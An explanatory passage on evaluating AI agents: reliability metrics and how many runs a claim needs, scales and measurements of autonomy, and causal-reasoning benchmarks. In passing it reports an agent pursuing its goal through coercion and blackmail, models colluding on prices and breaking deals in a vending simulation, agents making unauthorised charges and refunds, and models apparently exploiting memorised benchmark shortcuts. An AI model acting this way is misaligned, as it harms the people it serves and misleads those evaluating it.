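Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 have success rates equally far from 50%, so the formula for outcome consistency gives neither an advantage. The gap in their consistency is small, given that GPT-5.5 solves almost four times as many tasks.

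GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962. Claude 3 Haiku broke one in 64.1% of runs, with an average severity of 0.7. Almost all the improvement comes from fewer violations, since the remaining violations are nearly as bad as before. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but for these three agents the average severity is above the value for "medium".

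These severity scores rest on very little data. The published percentages fit three runs of each task better than five (79.5% is 62 out of 78). If each task was run three times, only five of GPT-5.5's runs contained a violation.

### Errors in the benchmark

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* dashboard for the original version lists incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the problems. Rabanser and colleagues compared the two versions and found much higher success rates and better calibration on the correct tasks. An agent that correctly solves a task and says so confidently will wrongly look overconfident if an incorrect answer key marks it as failed. Consistency did not improve in the same way, since a wrong key can fail an agent on every run,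 which still counts as consistent.

Even an agent that does no work can get a steady score, because in some airline tasks the correct response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ended every conversation immediately scored 38% on the original airline tasks, on both pass@k and pass^k for any k. The GPT-4o agent had averaged about 35% on those tasks. Testers can easily catch this problem by running a do-nothing agent first.

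### When variation is useful

One objection to measuring consistency is that some users want variety. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be a poor one. They recommend leaving out or giving less weight to any metric that conflicts with the system's purpose.

The objection applies mainly to the trajectory metrics, which lower an agent's score for taking a new route. Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded. A novelist may want ten different plots from ten requests, but would still prefer all ten to be good. Variation in quality is useful only when the bad attempts can easily be discarded, and then pass@k is the better measure.

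### Newer results

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, published in August 2026, tested later models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but solved only 17.60% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.89%. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth by average success rate, at 58.31%, but its pass^20 was not far below that average, so on this benchmark it resembles the steady agent much more than the erratic one.

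These pass^20 figures are probably a little high, because they come from a simple estimate instead of a count of the tasks solved in all 20 runs. GPT-5.2, for example, has an estimated pass^20 of 11.75%, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in every run.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November benchmark of programming in unfamiliar projects, found a similar difference between the two strongest models it tested. Each attempted every task five times:

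| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher average success rate and pass@5, while GPT-6 Astra has the higher pass^5. A programmer with good automatic tests would probably choose Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right would choose Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most between runs of the same task, yet its overall benchmark score was the most stable from one round to the next because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore not evidence that an agent is reliable.

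A single run is also a poor guide to which tasks an agent can solve reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. On 50 tasks that several models repeated, the share of tasks whose scores varied between runs ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the model.

More attempts don't help when an agent fails the same way every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at tasks that require a series of analytical decisions. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring. Running such an agent again, or taking a majority vote among its answers, would mostly repeat the mistake.

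### How many runs a claim needs

Five successes out of five may look like perfect reliability, but an agent with a 55% chance of success would manage that about one time in twenty. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least r with 95% confidence, a tester who sees no failures needs enough runs to bring rⁿ down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln r, rounded up

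| Claimed success rate | Runs needed without a single failure |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

Each additional nine takes about ten times as many runs, so the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary for unsupervised high-stakes work would take about 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gave each agent 10,140 runs (507 tasks, 20 times each), which would be enough for the lower figure if none had failed, but not for the upper one. A single failure doesn't rule out a reliability claim, but it increases the number of runs needed, to 473 for a claim of 99%.

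The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and a fair sample of the work. Running one easy task 299 times satisfies neither condition. The steady agent would pass that test on any of the six tasks it can do, and its owner would learn nothing about the four it always fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates three things: variation between runs of the same task, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the estimate.

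Repeating a task tells testers less about an agent's average score than running a new one, and the results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* can be used to estimate how much less. For the Sonnet model, 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. Under the standard correction for grouped data, its 435 runs (87 tasks, five times each) give about as much information about the average as 106 independent runs. Testers who want to support a claim about a whole job therefore learn more from 299 different tasks than from 60 tasks run five times each, though they still need repeated runs to find out which tasks are safe to delegate.

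Failures can also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. Assuming the events were independent, they estimated that Waymo's rate was falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance.

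A reliability claim also stops applying when the system changes. Pan and colleagues want testers to repeat the affected parts of a test after any change to the model, instructions or tools, because the earlier runs used a different configuration. For example, a developer who fixes a fault after run 250 of 299 can't simply complete the remaining 49.

They also argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure and a description of the conditions it covers. Rabanser and colleagues agree that engineers normally require both, but think that neither exists yet for AI agents in general, since an agent may meet any website, tool or request. The requirement is realistic for a specific job. For example, a firm can draw 299 cases at random from its bookkeepers' work and decide in advance what counts as a mistake. For a generally intelligent system, evaluators can make a reliability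 claim only about a stated collection of tasks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using the Princeton metrics, setting a minimum for each before testing begins, and reporting them separately. An agent's excellent consistency then can't make up for a tendency to make confident mistakes.

For a definition like Gary Marcus's, the minimums should be based on human performance, but there is little evidence about how consistent people are. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but that success rate doesn't show whether the same person would get the same question right five times. Testers can't just repeat the question, because people remember their earlier answers. Testers would need several versions of each task, equally difficult but with different details, and would have to give the same versions to the machine.

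## Measuring autonomy

Most tests of time horizons and reliability measure how often an agent succeeds without human help, but not how much help it would have needed to complete the tasks it failed. An agent that fails half its tasks because it lacks a password is much closer to doing the job than one that needs constant correction, yet both could have the same success rate.

### Ability, permission and goals

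People use "autonomy" to mean the ability to work without help, permission to do so, or the choice of one's own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mentions the philosophical distinction between positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, and negative freedom, the absence of certain external constraints. These correspond to the first two meanings, ability and permission. An agent that can close a company's monthly accounts alone but has to wait for a signature on every payment has the ability without the permission.

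Testers can measure an agent's ability by withholding help and seeing how far the success rate falls. They can determine its permissions without running it, by looking up which tools it has, which actions need approval and how much it may spend. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which is cheaper and less risky than a live test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) accepts code inspection as a preliminary step but objects that it misses how the agent and its user interact. For example, an agent with permission to finish a job may still stop every few minutes to ask a question.

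Choosing goals is harder to test, partly because every capable agent chooses some. An agent told to repair a program may decide to write a test first, but that is only a step towards a goal someone else set. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their top level of "goal complexity" for agents that can also generate their own goals without limit. A tester could look for this by giving an agent tools, a budget and no task, then recording what it pursues, whether it returns to the same goal in other runs, and whether it continues when it meets an obstacle. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the goal might come from a stray phrase in the scaffold's instructions.

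Bad behaviour isn't good evidence that an agent has formed new goals either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on European Union law, describes an agent that correctly identified its assigned goal but pursued it through coercion and blackmail, which no reasonable user would have permitted.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known scale is for cars and comes from SAE, an engineering association. Its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from no driving automation (0) to full automation (5). At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready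 to take over. At level 4, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Level 4* (2024), the car also handles its own fallback when something goes wrong, though only within its intended conditions, and the user isn't expected to step in.

A car's automation level depends on the role its designers gave the driver, not on what the driver does. Somebody who ignores the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The level therefore doesn't show how well the car drives.

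NIST, the US standards institute, sponsored ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a scale for robots and uncrewed vehicles that takes the difficulty of the work into account. A washing machine needs no human help during a wash, but the ALFUS group did not want to call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore has separate scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. One measure of independence is the share of the mission that operators spend interacting with the machine. The group thought combining the three scores into one number would probably oversimplify.

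Three newer scales for AI systems use similar numbers for different things. Morris and colleagues describe the role of the AI, Feng and colleagues the role of the user, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel how much the system does independently:

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Absent | (no such level) | Only what a person dictates |
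| 1 | A tool for routine sub-tasks | An operator who directs the work | One automated task |
| 2 | A consultant, active only when a person calls on it | A collaborator who shares the planning and the work | Several tasks, with a person ready to take over |
| 3 | A collaborator on equal terms | A consultant who gives advice and preferences | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4 | An expert that leads, with human guidance | An approver who removes obstacles and signs off on important actions | All tasks in certain circumstances |
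| 5 | A fully autonomous agent | An observer who can only watch or switch it off | All tasks, without oversight |

Both scales use the term "consultant", but at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale it means an AI that helps a person, while at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale it means a person who advises an AI. The scales also treat capability differently. Morris and colleagues expect their level 5 to require a general system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Feng and colleagues reply in effect that a weak agent can work alone on simple tasks and a strong one can check with its user before every step.

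Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank autonomy by how much the model controls the program, rather than by what people do. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. For software teams, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) classifies autonomy by whether an agent has the authority to carry out tasks, break them into parts, start new ones, or change how the team works together.

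Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report, plans a repair, and writes and runs code for an hour. It contacts a person only to get missing passwords and to ask for approval before it changes the live product, which takes three minutes of the person's time. My reading of the definitions would be too generous if it gave this agent one level, so the table shows the most natural placement on each scale:

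| Scale | Placement of the coding agent | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The agent leads and a person gives feedback |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The person only removes obstacles and approves |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 3 of 5 | A person still makes the critical decision |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top level, "fully autonomous" | The agent writes and runs new code |
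| SAE, by analogy | Level 3 of 5 | A person has to be available when the agent asks |
| NIST's ALFUS | No single level | People are involved for 5% of the hour, and the difficulty of the work needs its own scores |

The two scales differ more if the owner changes the settings. When a person has to approve every command, the agent drops to about level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale but stays at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table, because it still writes and runs new code. (Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent on a sealed-off computer.) An agent that runs a shop unsupervised for a year with a fixed set of tools would be near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table. Anyone who calls a system "level 4" or "fully autonomous" therefore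 needs to name the scale and describe the settings.

### Counting human help

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries the tasks alone. If it misses a pass mark set in advance, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. Starting from no help can take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to pass and adjusting from there.

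Reducing the result to one level throws away most of what the test could show. It is more useful to report success as a function of the help allowed:

1. Fix the tasks, the agent's permissions, and its budget of time and money.
2. Decide who the helpers are and what they may do. An expert helper can solve a task while seeming to give a hint.
3. Run every task several times with no help, then in fresh runs with at most one piece of help, then two, and so on.
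4. Log each instance of help: who started it, what kind it was, and how many minutes it took.
5. Publish the success rate for every amount of help.

The kind of help an agent needs matters because some requests have little to do with ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work on its own. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it needed test results or diagnostic information, and in 12% it lacked passwords or other access. When users interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A correction is much better evidence of a weakness than a request for a password that only the user has.

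Now suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and both developers advertise 80% success. The figures are invented:

| Corrections allowed per task | Independent agent | Assisted agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 35% |
| 1 | 82% | 55% |
| 2 | 83% | 70% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% |

The independent agent reached 80% alone, while the assisted agent needed up to three corrections per task to reach it. Suppose the helper made all three corrections on every task because nobody could tell in advance which tasks would succeed without them. If a person would take an hour on each of 100 tasks and software can identify the failures, the independent agent leaves its owner 20 hours of work. At five minutes per correction, the assisted agent's owner spends 25 hours on corrections and another 20 on the failed tasks, or 45 hours in total. If someone also has to watch for 20 minutes per task to notice the mistakes,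 the total rises to about 78 hours. The assisted agent then saves only about 22 of the original 100 hours, compared with 80 for the independent agent.

Some of the assisted agent's improvement might come from extra attempts rather than the advice. Testers can check this by replacing each correction with the message "try again". If three such messages raised the agent's success rate from 35% to 60%, only 20 of the 45 points gained with corrections would be due to their content.

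An agent that asks for less help isn't always better, because it may guess at an ambiguous instruction and ruin the work. The log should therefore include failures that asking a question would have prevented. People doing the same job need help too, so testers should also log the help they get.

Testers should also run agents with human help, not only without it. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that can do so only if a person clicks "approve". A safety test that allowed no help would rate the second agent as less dangerous, although the two pose similar risks.

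### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's study of millions of interactions measures what people let agents do, which depends on both what the agents can do and what users permit. A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

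People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems likely, though experienced users may also attempt harder work, which would need more correction.

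The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests some awareness of uncertainty, but the study couldn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. But people attempting bigger tasks could also have produced smooth growth. Anthropic also mentions METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges it isn't directly comparable with running time.

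The company's internal figures come closer to measuring success relative to the amount of human help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, but the set of tasks was not fixed, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and the model, the product and users' habits could all have changed over that period.

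Several other things besides ability affect such figures:

- **Trust.** People grant more freedom as they get used to an agent, even if the agent stays the same. A later study by Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so trust could grow quickly.
- **The interface.** Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, which makes new users look more cautious.
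- **The mix of users.** The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers tend to give the agent less freedom.
- **Misunderstanding.** Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study in which some users misjudged when they needed to take over.

Run time can be a misleading measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous, while an agent stuck in a loop can run for hours without succeeding. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, users stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

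Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by customers' agents outside Claude Code. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex work (67%) than on the simplest work (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower.

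### Long runs without supervision

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a business alone for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is an average over five runs. Nobody helps the agent and no real money is at stake, so the benchmark tests ability while holding permission to act constant.

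*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models could evidently keep a business going and form strategies without supervision, but some of those strategies would cause problems in a real company. The balance is also hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would have earned against the same competitors.

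Project Vend, by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, put a Claude model in charge of a real vending business. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase the agent could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but lost money through accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers talked it into. Results improved in a second phase with a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles. The experimenters made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

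AI Village gives teams of agents open-ended assignments such as raising money for charity. AISI groups it with Project Vend as a field test that found surprising limitations in realistic settings, but doesn't report its success rates or how often humans helped. AI Village is therefore weaker evidence than Vending-Bench about how far current agents can work alone, although its assignments resemble ordinary work more than a simulation does.

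### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people increase as they give up more control. Errors can accumulate over many steps, and an agent with access to several systems can do more damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. Developers can block some of these dangers in advance by deciding which code an agent can run, but an agent that writes and runs its own code might get around those limits. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that would justify full autonomy, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

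Their historical example is from 1980, when US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar conclusion about AI agents: they consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is robustly in line with human aims and its capabilities are very limited.

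One reply is that human involvement can make the result worse. Feng and colleagues note that users would introduce errors when information is too complex for them to follow. They also warn that disengaged users may approve actions less carefully. The people in 1980 were useful because they had other warning systems to check, but a tired user approving a fortieth command has no such independent evidence.

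Anthropic similarly opposes rules that require approval of every action, and wants people to be able to monitor agents and step in. The company sells agents and benefits when customers give them more freedom, but its argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is also consistent with the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who want people to keep some control but don't demand approval of every step. The stronger objection to their position is that their table puts ordinary coding agents in the forbidden category, even when a person can stop the agent at any moment and its code runs on an isolated computer.

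The dispute is about whether a system should be permitted to work alone, not whether it is able to. Evaluators can measure that ability in a closed environment, where mistakes have no outside consequences, and the owner can still require approval when the system does real work.

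## Testing causal reasoning with questions

Causal understanding matters more when a system works alone, because it has to predict what its actions will do with nobody checking. The easiest way to test for it is to ask the system questions whose answers depend on causes. But a system can often answer these correctly without reasoning about causes, because the answers were in its training data or the questions follow a pattern it has learned.

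### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- **Association**, or seeing. P(y|x) is the probability of y in the cases where x happens to be true.
- **Intervention**, or doing. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody sets x from outside.
- **Counterfactual**, or imagining. P(yₓ|x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, when in fact x′ and y′ happened.

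Suppose storms follow 70% of low readings on the barometer from the first section, but occur on only 10% of days overall. P(storm|low needle) is then 70%, while P(storm|do(low needle)) is 10%, the rate for all days. One counterfactual question is whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts what a doctor can conclude from a symptom at the first level, and whether aspirin will cure a headache at the second.

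### Which kidney-stone treatment is better

A 1986 study by Charig and colleagues, now a standard example in textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), compared two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B needed only a small puncture. The table shows how many patients each treatment cured:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
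| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arose because doctors considered stone size when they chose a treatment, rather than assigning treatments at random. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of A's patients had them, compared with 23% of B's.

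The 78% and 83% are P(success|A) and P(success|B). Someone choosing a treatment needs P(success|do(A)) and P(success|do(B)), the success rates if every patient received A or every patient received B. The adjustment formula gives them:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) × P(z), summed over every value of z

Here x is the treatment, y is success and z is the size of the stone. P(z) is the share of all 700 patients with stones of that size, whichever treatment they had.

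1. There were 357 patients with small stones and 343 with large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.
2. For A, 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.475 + 0.358 = 0.833.
3. For B, 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.442 + 0.337 = 0.779.

Treatment A is therefore better, by about 83% to 78%. The raw figures were misleading because each treatment's results were weighted by its own mix of patients.

Adjusting isn't always right, though. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes a case where the two groups are patients with and without an infection after the operation, and the treatment affects the risk of infection. Preventing infections would then be one of the ways a treatment works, and adjusting for infection would remove that benefit from the comparison. The raw figures would be the right ones, and B would be better. The table could be the same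 in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing what influenced what.

### Why data from one level can't settle the next

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalizes this point. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains, for any causal model that yields answers to the association questions, another yields the same answers to them but different answers about interventions. Data from a million more patients would make the percentages in the table more precise but wouldn't show whether to adjust.

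Similarly, knowing the effects of interventions isn't always enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a perfect randomized trial found that A cures 73 of every 100 patients with large stones and B cures 69. These results don't determine whether A would have cured a patient for whom B failed. If A cures everyone B cures and four more, it would have worked for only 4 of B's 31 failures, or 13%. But if the two treatments suit different people, A might have worked for all 31, and the trial results would be the same.

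The theorem has exceptions, which are causal models in which a lower level determines a higher one. In the version of the theorem in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), these models have "measure zero", so a model picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

The theorem applies only to data without further assumptions. Anyone who knows that stone size influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, and that nothing else important did, can calculate the treatment's effect from the table. Language models can get this kind of knowledge from text, since medical books state what causes what. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on text must fail at causal questions, but it leaves open whether the model can do more than repeat causal statements.

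### The "causal parrots" dispute

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. *CausalEval* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 got 81% right with a basic prompt, and that GPT-4 reached 96% with a better one. That beat the traditional statistical methods, but the comparison was uneven because those methods had to work from measurements, while the models could use the variables' names. Anyone who already knows that altitude affects temperature can answer without any data.

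Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models cannot be causal. "Altitude lowers temperature" is a causal fact, but a model can learn it by mere association, as a pattern of words that tend to occur together. They suspect that whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference, its training text stated the relevant causal facts. In their own tests, the models of the time were not good even at repeating such facts.

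One reply is that there are two ways to reach a causal conclusion, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* One is to know it from experience, as we know that a hot stove burns, and the other is to apply formal rules that hold whatever the variables are. If a model applies such rules correctly to a case that appears nowhere in its training text, it can't be reciting the answer. It may have learned the rules from textbooks, as students do. This reply seems good enough for a definition of AGI based on behaviour, provided that models can apply the rules to new cases. If the parrot argument is right, they will fail when no stored fact can help.

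### Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues tested that prediction with Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables with names like A, B and C. Each question lists all the correlations among two to six variables, rules out hidden ones, and asks whether some causal claim must follow. For example:

- A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. It follows that A causes C, because if C caused A, or if A and B were linked through C in any other way, A and B would be correlated too.
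- A, B and C all correlate, but A and C are independent among cases with the same value of B. It doesn't follow that A causes B, because B could just as well cause A.

Fewer than one claim in five is valid, and a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time on the test questions. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

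Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of valid claims that it answers "yes" to. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with about 20 for tossing a coin and 0 for always answering "no".

Training on the dataset helped a lot, but only on questions with familiar wording. One small language model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 95 after training. Its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 68 when they renamed A, B, C as Z, Y, X. Neither change would make much difference to a person who understood the rule.

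Reasoning models did much better without special training. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the steps of a standard method for working out causes from correlations. It scored 66 when the steps were in a single prompt and 84 when they were split into four. The model had no facts about the letters to recite, so this is evidence against the stronger version of the parrot argument. But the prompts supplied the method, so the result is better evidence that the model can follow a causal procedure than that it would have thought of one.

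### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, another question set from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a situation, including which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and has a yes-or-no answer. The kidney-stone problem would fit this format. GPT-4 originally got 62% right overall. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a prompt that guided it through the reasoning raised its accuracy to 83% on association questions, but only to 68% on interventions.

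Current models have nearly closed that gap. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 questions. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, both with reasoning turned on.

Clarke and colleagues then tried a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, a few of the probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". After training on other CLadder questions, it got 86.8% right. A program can answer many questions about the average effect of a treatment just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect".

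The results differ greatly between types of question:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the people who were treated | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Whether to adjust for another variable | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals where fixed rules decide the outcome | 48.6% | 94.0% |

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the description of what affects what from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the questions lacked probabilities needed for the calculation, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made GPT-5.2 go from always answering correctly to almost always answering incorrectly.

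They conclude that the models were most likely trained on CLadder questions and learned the shortcuts. That may well be true of the first two rows of the table, where a program with no knowledge of causes does about as well as the models or better. It is less convincing for the last row, where the random forest does no better than chance and GPT-5.5 gets 94%, although GPT-5.5 might be using subtler patterns. The deletion test result also has an explanation that doesn't depend on training on the questions. They used familiar situations, so a model could guess the missing information, as a person would if the sentence saying that smoking affects lung cancer were deleted.

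Clarke and colleagues' other evidence comes from CounterBench, a second set of questions about counterfactuals, on which every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. But they asked for one-word answers, and models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, so the format may partly explain the low scores. *CounterBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the questions, reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 89.9% with a prompting method that guides it through the steps.

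### Controls for recall and shortcuts

The simplest way to control for remembered facts is to use invented names. If "zorp" affects both "blick" and "wug" in a question, no fact about zorp can help. Reversing real facts is a stricter control, because common sense then gives the wrong answer. For example, the model might have to reason from the premise that smoking protects the lungs. CLadder has sets of both kinds, and GPT-5.5 got 94.1% right with nonsense words and 95.2% with facts that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary questions. It evidently wasn't just reciting facts about the world. But these questions come from the same templates as the others, so the shortcuts that the random forest used could still work.

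CausalProbe-2024 drew its questions from recent writing to guard against memorized text, but this works only until new models are trained on that writing. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) still uses one of CausalProbe-2024's question sets, though the source texts could by then be in a new model's training data. Generating new questions with a public program isn't enough either, since a model can learn the program's patterns. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program private, or at least reporting how well a simple model does after training on the public questions.

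Matched questions are nearly identical but test different levels of causal reasoning. "The needle falls. Is a storm more likely?" and "Somebody pushes the needle down. Is a storm more likely?" have opposite answers. A model that treats every question as about association gets half of them right, which may look like partial understanding, but it never gets both questions in a pair right. Testers should therefore give credit only for complete pairs. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) similarly pairs factual and counterfactual versions of a question. *CausalFlip* (2026) uses questions that a model can't answer correctly by matching familiar wording, and found that teaching a model the intermediate causal steps improved its accuracy.

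A convincing test would use new templates with invented names, include matched pairs, and show that a simple program trained on similar questions does badly. None of these controls is enough on its own.

### Results on newer tests

Some newer tests replace yes-or-no questions with longer tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), for example, tests agents on causal data analysis. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96% and 90% on two groups of tasks, compared with 81% and 69% for GPT-5.5. It was also more consistent, passing 94% and 87% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 71% and 64% for GPT-5.5.

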